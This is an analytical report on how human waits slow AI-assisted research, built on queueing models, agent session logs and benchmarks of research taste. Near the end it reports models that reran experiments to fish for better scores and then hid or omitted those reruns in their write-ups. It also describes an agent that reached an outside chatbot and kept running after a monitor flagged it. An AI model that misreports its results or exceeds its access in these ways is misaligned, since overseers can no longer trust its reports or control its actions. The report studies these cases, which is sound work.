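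Pistillo and colleagues warn that this gives companies, especially those racing competitors, a growing reason to remove the people who remain. The same six-hour safety check slows research by a larger percentage as the other human turns disappear. In the example with computation, it reduces the speed of research by 12% when it is one of four human turns and by 19% when it is the only one. Without the computation, the reduction grows from 24% to 81%.

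## Why adding people removes only part of the delay

A company that wants to keep people in its research loops could hire more of them. With enough staff, it can almost eliminate delays from absence and queueing, but thinking still takes as long as before, or longer if the person on duty doesn't know the project. Hiring therefore helps less when thinking makes up more of the turnaround time.

### Absence

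Suppose staff work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, while agents run day and night and send requests at random moments. Of the week's 168 hours, people are present for 40. They are away for 64 hours on the four nights between working days, and for another 64 from Friday evening to Monday morning. A request that arrives on one of the 16-hour nights waits eight hours on average, and one that arrives over the weekend waits 32. The average for all requests is:

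(40/168 × 0) + (64/168 × 8) + (64/168 × 32) = 15.2 hours

The weekend accounts for 12.2 of those hours, although it is no longer than the four nights combined. More requests arrive during a long absence, and each waits longer on average, so the total waiting time grows with the square of the absence's length. Covering the weekend therefore removes more delay per hour of cover than covering the nights.

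| When someone is present | Eight-hour shifts a week | People needed per post | Average wait for someone to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 17:00, weekdays | 5 | 1 | 15.2 hours |
| 9:00 to 17:00, every day | 7 | 1.4 | 5.3 hours |
| 9:00 to 1:00 at night, every day | 14 | 2.8 | 1.3 hours |
| Round the clock | 21 | 4.2 | 0 |

Round-the-clock shifts remove this wait completely, at the price of a little over four people for every post, before holidays and illness.

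Requests don't arrive at random, because an agent that is already waiting sends no more. An agent that needs an answer after every hour of work would send 40 requests a week, all of them during or at the end of office hours, and the average wait would be only 3.2 hours. But the agent would be idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours, so a lot of time can be lost even when the average wait is short.

Meetings also count as absences, so the same rule applies to them. Four separate one-hour meetings in an eight-hour day make the average request wait 15 minutes, while a single four-hour meeting makes it wait an hour. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown. Hiring people to shorten waits can therefore create new ones.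 In Liang's model, the best team size shrinks as agents improve, because each person's agents produce more work for the team to coordinate.

### Queueing

Even when someone is on duty, a request may have to wait its turn. The standard model for estimating this delay is the single-server queue, in which requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order, taking longer on some than on others.

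Call the arrival rate λ requests an hour, the service rate μ requests an hour, and the mean time from request to answer T. Since λ requests arrive each hour and each stays for T hours, a new one finds λT requests ahead of it on average. Each of those takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new one:

T = (λT + 1)/μ

Solving for T gives:

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a request can handle six an hour. If three arrive each hour, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is 20 minutes. At five an hour it is 60 minutes, and at 5.7 it is 200. Going from five to 5.7 adds 14% more requests but more than triples the delay. At six or more, the queue grows without limit.

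These delays occur because requests arrive at irregular intervals and take different amounts of time to review. If a request arrived exactly every 12 minutes and took exactly 10 minutes to review, none would wait. Real requests bunch together, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any spare time to catch up.

More reviewers help enormously at first. This table gives the mean time in minutes when any reviewer can take any request:

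| Requests an hour | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 60 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| 5.7 | 200 | 12.9 | 10.4 |

At 5.7 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer saves more than three hours per request, and adding a third saves another two and a half minutes. Hiring more reviewers can't reduce the delay below the ten minutes a reviewer spends thinking about each request.

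The benefit is smaller if the reviewers can't cover for each other. If each reviewer handles requests from only half of the agents, the mean time per request is 19 minutes instead of 13, because one reviewer sometimes has nothing to do while the other has a queue. The benefit can also disappear if the company uses the second reviewer to direct more agents. With twice as many requests, 11.4 an hour, the mean time goes back up to about 103 minutes.

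The simple queue model overstates the delay in some ways. A company has a limited number of agents, so the queue can't grow forever, and an agent with a question may have other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can look for the missing information itself, ask the person, or continue with the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, since the person may reply before that work runs out.

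In their model, the order of answers also matters. Scoring each question separately can't give the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. A method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut total costs, including those of delays, searches and interruptions, by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The company can use this method without hiring anyone, but it needs to know how urgent each task is.

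Agents are poor at conveying urgency. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) recounts an Anthropic engineer's complaint that agents raise the equivalent of an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with the same level of concern. People then have to sort agents' requests by urgency as well as answer them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls human attention the bottleneck for agent output at the company and describes employees building tools just to keep track of their agents.

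### Thinking, and handing over to someone else

Once someone has started on a request, a colleague can rarely speed up the answer. Suppose the half-hour decision about near-copies of web pages consists of ten minutes of reading the summary and twenty of weighing the result. Two researchers could each read half the summary in five minutes, but they would then have to tell each other what they had read. If that takes another five minutes and they weigh the result together for twenty, the decision still takes half an hour and now uses an hour of staff time, though it may well be a better decision.

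Reading everything that an Anthropic engineer's or researcher's agents write in a week would take 424 hours, according to figures Hochstein reports. Eleven full-time readers could read it all in a week, but an odd result in one reader's share might matter only because of something in another's, and nobody would have seen both.

Some requests can be split between people. One colleague can check an experiment's code while another checks its statistics, so the review takes as long as the slower of the two checks. If any of several people may grant a permission, an agent can ask all of them and act on the first reply. This mostly reduces the time spent waiting for people who are away or busy with other requests, since whoever replies first still has to read the request.

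A substitute has to learn what the absent person already knew. The closest evidence on how hard this is comes from people returning to their own agents, which should be easier. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers with long experience of running several coding agents at once. After working in another window, one developer couldn't remember or find the instructions they had given the first agent. Seven kept written logs of decisions and results to help them resume work. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but developers missed these signals most consistently, and would come back to a session to find it stuck on a question.

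Better notes and displays help with part of this. Long and colleagues built a tool that planned the work, logged each agent's activity and flagged the agents that needed attention. Sixteen developers using it completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The tool made it easier to see which agent needed a person, but helped much less with judging what the agent had done.

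A substitute who needs longer per request also lengthens the queue. If catching up raises the time per request from ten minutes to fifteen, the substitute can handle four requests an hour instead of six. When three requests arrive an hour, the mean time to complete one, including the wait, rises from 20 minutes to 60. Only five of the 40 added minutes are spent working on the request, and the rest are spent waiting.

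At night, even a slow and mediocre substitute can be worth having. The near-copies loop took 24 hours with its usual researcher and would take about ten if someone who knew the project always answered at once. Suppose substitutes spend an extra hour and a half catching up and choose a useless experiment one time in five. Each loop then takes a little over eleven and a half hours, and each useful loop about fourteen and a half, which is still much quicker than waiting for the researcher. The company has to run a quarter more experiments per useful result. These figures assume that someone notices a bad choice by the next loop. If a bad choice misdirects the project for a week, it would have been better to wait until morning.

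### How many agents one person can direct

Robotics researchers met a similar staffing problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that a person can operate effectively at once the *fan-out*. It depends on how long a robot can work before it needs attention, which they call neglect time, and on how much of the operator's time each interaction takes:

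fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

If an agent runs for 50 minutes unattended and then needs 10 minutes of a person's time, the fan-out is (10 + 50)/10 = 6. The person attends to the other five agents during those 50 minutes and gets back to the first just as it stops. At that rate, a company with 600 agents needs 100 people to direct them.

These proportions are realistic. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) handles three to eight projects at a time and was running one- to two-hour jobs on four of them. With 90-minute jobs, four agents leave the developer 30 minutes for each interaction before any agent has to wait. But most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed ran only two to four agents at once, and several factors the formula omits would lower the number.

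Timing is one cause of the delay. Six agents that each need ten minutes of a person's time every hour keep that person fully busy, so they avoid waiting only if they take turns perfectly. If the runs and the answers vary randomly in length, some agents stop at the same moment and queue, while at other times none needs an answer, which leaves the person idle about a fifth of the time. The mean time from an agent stopping to getting its answer rises from ten minutes to about 24, and the six agents finish 4.8 pieces of work an hour instead of six.

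Interactions also take longer as the number of agents grows, because the person has to work out which agent needs help and remember what it was doing. If each agent beyond the first adds one minute to every interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from six to between four and five. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining context is the ultimate limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

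Some delay comes from problems that nobody notices in time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied operators of a highly automated system who had to step in only for exceptions. Vehicles still waited when operators lost track of the situation, and these waits reduced the number of vehicles one person could handle by 36% compared with a model without waits. The same reduction would lower the number of agents per person from six to just under four, and the company with 600 agents would need about 156 people. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that such lapses cause longer waits when operators are busier, so running people close to their limit makes the problem worse.

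Trust also affects how long people leave an agent to work alone. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could run on their own in a maze, and found that users left them alone for less time than that. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Similarly, a researcher who checks an agent every ten minutes gets no benefit from its ability to work for an hour.

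The formula also treats the robots' tasks as independent, an assumption Crandall and Cummings (2007) state in their own work on robot teams. Research tasks often depend on one another. One developer told Long and colleagues that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have. If each experiment in a project depends on the last, the project may have work for only one agent at a time, whatever the fan-out.

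Faster agents reduce fan-out. Olsen and Wood had people search mazes with simulated robots. With robots that could bounce off obstacles, the average fan-out was 4.4 at the lowest speed and 1.6 at five times that speed, because the faster robots got stuck sooner. Similarly, if the agent in the example were ten times as fast, it would finish its 50 minutes of work in five, and the fan-out would drop from six to 1.5. Each piece of work would take 15 minutes from start to answer instead of an hour. But the person could still answer only six requests an hour, so the total output would stay at six pieces an hour unless the agents could do more work between questions.

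## How long agents wait for people

Coding agents log the time of every event in a session, so anyone with the logs can calculate how long an agent waited for its next message. A group at the University of Washington has done this for its own sessions, and Anthropic has published a similar figure for its staff. In both places, agents spent most of their session time waiting for people. It is harder to work out how much research this delayed.

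### Waits in a university research group

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions came from the group's own daily work building and testing computer systems for research, which is fairly close to the coding side of AI research. The group wanted to make agents cheaper to run. It helps to know how long people usually take to reply, because if they take too long, the provider clears the conversation from fast memory and has to process it again.

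A session in these logs is one continuous conversation with an agent, and it may stay open for days. The developer makes a request, the agent works alone until it gives a final response, and then nothing happens until the developer writes again. A wait is the time between the last logged event and the developer's next message. Zhu and colleagues label this time "human thinking", but it also includes typing, lunch, sleep and time when the developer has forgotten about the session.

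The group has since published figures from a larger set of logs on its website, SyFI TraceLab. The two sets give similar results, but their figures shouldn't be mixed.

| | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a model in the logs | 357,161 | 665,453 |
| Median wait | 1.4 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 90th percentile (nine in ten waits are shorter) | 20.6 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 13.9 hours | about 11.2 hours |
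| Mean wait | 46.7 minutes | 39 to 40 minutes, depending on the agent |
| Share of session time spent waiting | 92.3% | about 90% for Claude Code, 94% for Codex |

Most replies are quick. An average adult can read about 340 words in 86 seconds, so a typical developer was probably at the screen, skimming the response and typing the next request. In the website's data, 70% to 80% of waits ended within five minutes, but together they made up less than 3% of the idle time. About one wait in 20 to 28 lasted more than an hour, and these waits made up roughly 90% of the idle time. In the longest, a developer came back to a session after 31 days.

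Session lengths are just as uneven. In the paper's data, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, and the agent worked for about 40 minutes of that. The median session lasted five minutes and had no wait, because the developer made one request and wrote nothing more in that session. The 92.3% is a share of the total hours across all sessions, and a few sessions that developers left open for days contributed most of those hours.

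The result depends heavily on the treatment of long waits. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at an hour, the human share fell from 92.3% to 64.3%. Excluding waits of more than an hour lowers it further. According to SyFI TraceLab, waits of up to an hour make up 11.6% of the idle time in Claude Code. In 100 hours of session time, the agent works for about 10 and is idle for about 90, of which 10.4 are in these shorter waits. Without the long waits, people would account for 10.4 of the remaining 20.4 hours, or 51%. The same calculation for Codex gives 58%. People would therefore still account for at least half of the remaining time even if every long wait came from an abandoned session.

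Nearly all of this waiting came between requests, about 32,000 hours for both agents together. Agents also stop in the middle of a request, for instance to get permission to run a command, but those stops seem to have added little delay. For most Codex commands, Zhu and colleagues could compare how long a command took to run with how long the agent waited for its result. The difference came to 78 hours over about 253,000 tool uses, or roughly a second each. That includes start-up and other technical overhead as well as permissions, although the researchers suspect that human approvals cause some of the rare longer delays.

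Claude Code can also ask the developer a question partway through a task. The answer can take minutes, but these questions are logged as tool use by the agent, so the wait is not included in the human share.

### Waits at Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic's staff in October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in interactive sessions, the ones an employee directs, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for human input. The researchers used personnel records, logs of agent activity, calendars, Slack messages and managers' scorecards from job interviews, and they interviewed 17 employees, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. Their data cover lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers.

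This figure falls between the University of Washington's 92% and the 64% it got by capping long waits. The gap between the two organisations' figures may therefore come only from different rules for when an abandoned session ends.

By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio excludes fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. With those included, agents' hours had passed people's in March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing a Guardian article, gives the month as May, perhaps because that figure counts only interactive agents.

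The 80% and the six-to-one ratio together suggest that employees keep many sessions open at once. Suppose both figures describe the same sessions. If the six hours count only the time when agents were running, they make up a fifth of session time. Each hour an employee works then corresponds to 30 hours of sessions, 24 of them spent waiting. That is equivalent to 30 open sessions for each person at a desk, or about seven if the sessions stay open around the clock and people work 40 hours a week. If the six hours include the waiting, there are six sessions per person at a desk, and the agents run for only 1.2 hours per human hour. In either case, most of an employee's agents have to wait most of the time, however promptly the employee works.

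Employees could not keep up with all these agents by reading faster. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
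| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read only a tenth of it would still spend 42 hours a week.

Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents, called "meta-work" in the study. They write specifications for runs with several agents, set one agent to review another's output, and give agents performance reviews. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and Hochstein puts it at 29% in the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. Bot Mutiny gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, a larger claim, since employees also spend time away from Claude. The estimate comes from an analysis of chat summaries, so it excludes time spent thinking about agents between chats.

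People also spend more time in meetings. Among technical staff who manage nobody, meeting hours rose 16% in a year. The growing number of agents has thus made each person's attention scarcer, both by adding requests and by adding other work that keeps people from answering them.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the study, and outside researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned its motives and framing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if people believe that customers' staff, rather than its product, cause delays. That is a reason for caution about the word "bottleneck", though the University of Washington group had no such interest and found an even larger idle share.

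### Longer runs and fewer interventions

People now step in less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. A separate Anthropic study of its engineers found that Claude Code was handling about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

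The longest runs also grew. Among all Claude Code users, the 99.9th percentile of time that Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was because new users, who doubled the user base by mid-February, brought different work, and because people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks. The median run stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout. The growth in the longest runs reflects a few ambitious users, while most people still worked with Claude in short exchanges.

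Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons it stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed runs. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for passwords or other access, and 11% to get approval. Users could perhaps have provided the clarification and access at the start, and these account for a quarter of the stops. The choice between approaches is harder to settle in advance because the options may only emerge during the work.

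Sometimes an agent does not wait for the user, because the user interrupts it while it is still running. Experienced users let Claude act without asking permission in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of new users. But they also interrupt it more often, in 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users.

OpenAI's newer figures cover harder research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

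| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates rose quickly, but a research loop usually contains several tasks. If a loop needs three consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and each has an independent 46% chance of being completed without help, a person would have to step in during about 90% of loops, down from about 99% at the March rate.

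OpenAI found earlier that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The October figures aren't directly comparable with that finding because the 65% of longer tasks that agents did not complete alone include failures.

An agent that stops less often can still spend more time waiting. A developer who expects the agent to respond in 45 seconds will usually stay, but one who expects it to take ten minutes may leave. Petridis (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied 12 people who use agents every day. They felt that watching a run of several minutes wasted their time, but switching to other work broke up their attention and made them lose the context they needed to resume. An agent that stops five times and gets a reply within two minutes each time waits at most ten minutes in total. A better agent that stops only once can wait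 an hour if its developer has just gone into an hour-long meeting.

### Idle agents and delayed research

The idle share is not a sound basis for estimating how much faster research would go if people answered instantly, because it covers every open session, including many that nobody needed to finish. If it did measure delay, Amdahl's law would imply that instant answers would make the work 13 times as fast when people take up 92.3% of the time, and five times as fast at Anthropic's figure of 80%.

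Some sessions wait because the work is finished. A developer who gets a working program may leave the window open and return three days later to ask for a small change. The log will then show a three-day wait, even though the program was in use the whole time. Other sessions wait because the person running them is busy with another agent. Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent writes no tokens and costs little, so a researcher may sensibly start ten and let nine wait.

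The University of Washington's method can also count computing time as time spent waiting for a person. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour training run, reports that the run has started and ends its response. If the developer comes back when the run finishes, the method counts all eight hours as human waiting, even though an earlier reply would have been useless because there was no result to read.

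The companies' output grew while their agents waited. At Anthropic, engineers' code contributions rose fivefold in six months, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). These figures measure throughput, so they don't rule out that each project was waiting on people. They do show that the amount of work done can grow rapidly even when agents are idle for a large share of the time. Neither an agent's running time nor its idle time measures how much research is gained or lost.

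The time agents spend idle can differ greatly from the time a project is delayed. In a hypothetical project, a researcher starts three agents at the same time. One writes a data filter and another writes an evaluation, and a training run can start once both are ready. The third redraws old charts, which the run doesn't need.

| Session | Agent works | Agent waits for the researcher | Session stays open |
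|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 2 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Evaluation | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Old charts | 1 hour | 20 hours | 21 hours |
| Total | 7 hours | 27 hours | 34 hours |

The agents are idle for 79% of their session time, almost the same share as at Anthropic. Instant answers would remove 27 hours of waiting but make the project only 1.25 times as fast, whereas Amdahl's law, applied to the totals, gives a speedup of nearly five times. The training run takes eight hours and starts after seven, when the filter is ready, so the result arrives after 15 hours. With instant answers, the filter would be ready after two hours and the evaluation after four, and the result would arrive after 12 hours.

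Session logs can also understate delay. Suppose the researcher reads the training result the next morning and discusses the next experiment with a new agent. The old session has no further message and the new one starts with a request, so neither log records the overnight wait, even if it was the longest delay in the project. This would hide the twelve-and-a-half-hour wait in the example loop at the start of this report. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data consists of a single request, so there could be many such gaps.

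The logs are good evidence that agents often stop and that the next human message sometimes comes many hours later. But they don't establish an upper or lower limit on how much people delay research. Whether those hours delayed the research depends on what the rest of the project was doing in the meantime.

### Measuring the delay itself

To find the delay on the critical path, a company would have to track research questions instead of sessions. For each question, it would log every step from the first request to the final decision, and note which earlier results each step needed. For each human turn, it would record when the request was ready, when the person opened it and when they answered. These times would separate absence and queueing from thinking.

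Agents' logs, chip schedules and calendars already contain many of these times. The dependencies are harder to get, because often only the researcher knows whether an experiment was waiting for a particular answer or would have gone ahead anyway. Someone would have to record this during the project, while the researcher still remembers it accurately.

An analyst could then work backwards from each decision. In the example above, the decision needed the training result, the training needed both pieces of code, and the filter was finished last. The critical path therefore runs through the filter and its five-hour wait. But immediately answering only that agent would save just one hour, because the training run would still have to wait for the evaluation. So the analyst can't simply add up the human waits on the critical path. They would have to recalculate the project's finishing time with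 every human wait cut to, say, ten minutes, and compare that with the actual time.

Even this calculation assumes that people would make the same decisions if they answered sooner. The company could test that by randomly assigning some questions to teams with a colleague on call who answers within ten minutes, and the rest to teams with their usual arrangements. It would compare how many days each decision took and how often later work overturned the decisions. The colleagues on call would have to be extra staff, since otherwise answering one group faster might make the other wait longer.

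The University of Washington's published logs already allow a small part of this. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of the conversations but kept the times and gave each user and project a consistent pseudonym. Anyone can therefore check whether a developer was writing to another agent during a wait, which would help separate busy people from absent ones. Joining sessions from the same project could also recover some of the overnight gaps between them. But without the text, nobody can tell from the logs which of those sessions needed an answer before the research could continue.

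## Which decisions still wait for a person

People in a research loop approve an agent's commands, check its code, choose the next experiment and occasionally decide whether to release a model. AI companies have already handed some of these decisions to software and are testing whether agents can make others. The companies deliberately keep a few for people, even though this takes more time.

### Frequent short waits and rare long ones

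The most frequent decisions are permissions for single actions, such as running a command or installing a program. Reviews of code and results come up less often but take longer, because the person has to read what the agent has done. A person chooses the next experiment about once per loop. The rarest decisions are go/no-go decisions about whether to start an expensive training run, scale up an experiment, deploy a model or loosen the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues use "authorization" to mean approving decisions like these, whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, make these decisions.

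A hypothetical four-week project might wait for people like this:

| Decision | Times in four weeks | Wait each time | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a single action | 300 | 4 minutes | 20 hours |
| Review of code or results | 15 | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Choice of the next experiment | 8 | 10 hours | 80 hours |
| Go/no-go on a large training run | 1 | 20 hours | 20 hours |

If every wait is on the critical path, the 300 permissions together delay the project by 20 hours, the same as the one go/no-go decision. Halving the time per permission would save ten hours, and so would getting the committee to answer ten hours sooner. The researcher would probably complain more about the permissions because there are 300 of them.

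Permissions may well take less time than this in practice. In the University of Washington's logs, stops in the middle of a request added only about a second per tool use. Companies have also given much of this work to software. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Reviewing a billion decisions at five seconds each would have taken people 1.4 million hours, a month's work for about 8,700 people.

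Another common delay, waiting for help with a broken experiment, is shrinking at OpenAI. Several teams there have held office hours to provide this help, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes the change to agents that are good at this kind of troubleshooting.

Reviews are harder to eliminate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes more code than people can easily check. A company can avoid this delay by replacing *blocking approvals*, which a person must give before work continues, with reviews done afterwards. But an agent can then make a problem worse before a review finds it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. An automated monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person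 began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

### Automation levels and who decides in late 2026

The scale that Epoch AI uses to rate research tasks separates doing the work from deciding about it, at least at the upper levels.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
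| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
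| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research and development. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and agents had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned it a level. Measured this way, the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

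About two-thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, where people still make decisions throughout the task. Even the work that Claude leads needs a person's approval, so the 26% doesn't measure the share of decisions that Claude makes. Pistillo and colleagues partly interpret it that way in their summary, as a sign that companies are handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Later in the report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover, which fits the evidence better.

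The figure is also weak because Claude was rating itself. It could be too high or too low, since it is usually clearer from work records who wrote something than who decided on it.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that an average can hide projects in which AI leads every task, and they want companies to report such projects separately. If Claude had an independent 26% chance of leading each of six tasks in a research loop, it would lead all six in only about one loop in 3,200. But tasks in the same project aren't independent. A project with clear goals and good automatic tests suits agents at every step, so AI may already lead everything in some projects while most of the company's work still depends on people.

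Google measures human involvement by code changes, about 88% of which still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This figure doesn't show that Google is less automated than Anthropic, because the two companies count different things. A code change can be much smaller than a research task, and a change that Claude "leads" under Anthropic's measure would count among Google's 88% if a person corrected its course once. Neither figure measures how long the agents waited.

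People still set the priorities at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone still has to define those tasks. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision.

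### Whether agents can choose the next experiment

Choosing experiments causes 80 of the 150 hours of waiting in the hypothetical project. If agents could choose experiments as well as people do, the company could remove most of that wait and still leave go/no-go decisions to people.

These decisions take *research taste*, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the part of this skill used after someone has picked the question. It has eight AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, each with a score to improve. The model being tested acts as the "Researcher", which describes experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. A second agent, the same one in every attempt, does the coding, so a model can't score well just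 because it programs well. Each attempt can use a single H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours of wall-clock time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same coding agent within the same limits. Each expert did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject before trying a problem. At least two experts tried each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt. If a model needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, it had a *compute multiplier* of 2. Only one experiment ran at a time, so a multiplier of 2 also halved the time spent waiting for experiments to run.

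Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to get as far as the expert did in 40. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months.

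This is the closest we have to a measurement of an idea from the AI 2027 debate, that AI might learn as much from one experiment as people learn from three. If a multiplier of 2.3 held for ordinary research, a company that let agents choose its experiments would need fewer of them and spend less time waiting for a person. But progress is easier to measure in TasteVal than in ordinary research. Scoring a result usually takes under ten minutes and involves little random noise, whereas researchers often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

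Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems to see how much it mattered. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops weren't statistically significant. The experts had also been able to see their scores, so the comparison was unfair to the models. Still, a loss of about half is plausible, because a model that has to build its own test may build a bad one.

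The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between runs of the same experiment, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a bad idea halfway, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

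None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models' submissions were adjustments, combinations or modifications of known methods. Of the experts' submissions, 72% were combinations of known methods and 8% were modifications. These results therefore don't show that people are still needed for invention. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, or the problems may not have required it.

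*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, which does require invention. Owen and Bye asked agents to develop a new way of improving a model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent human-written paper in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time.

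Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved a small one, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous assessment, Sol's gain was 35% of SDPO's. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of wall-clock time, its gain was only 15% of SDPO's.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 fully matched the original. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. So part of the agents' difficulty was carrying an idea through, including knowing when to persist with one that looks bad at first.

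Both main models also exaggerated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, so letting agents choose the experiments shifted people's work from choosing to reviewing rather than removing it.

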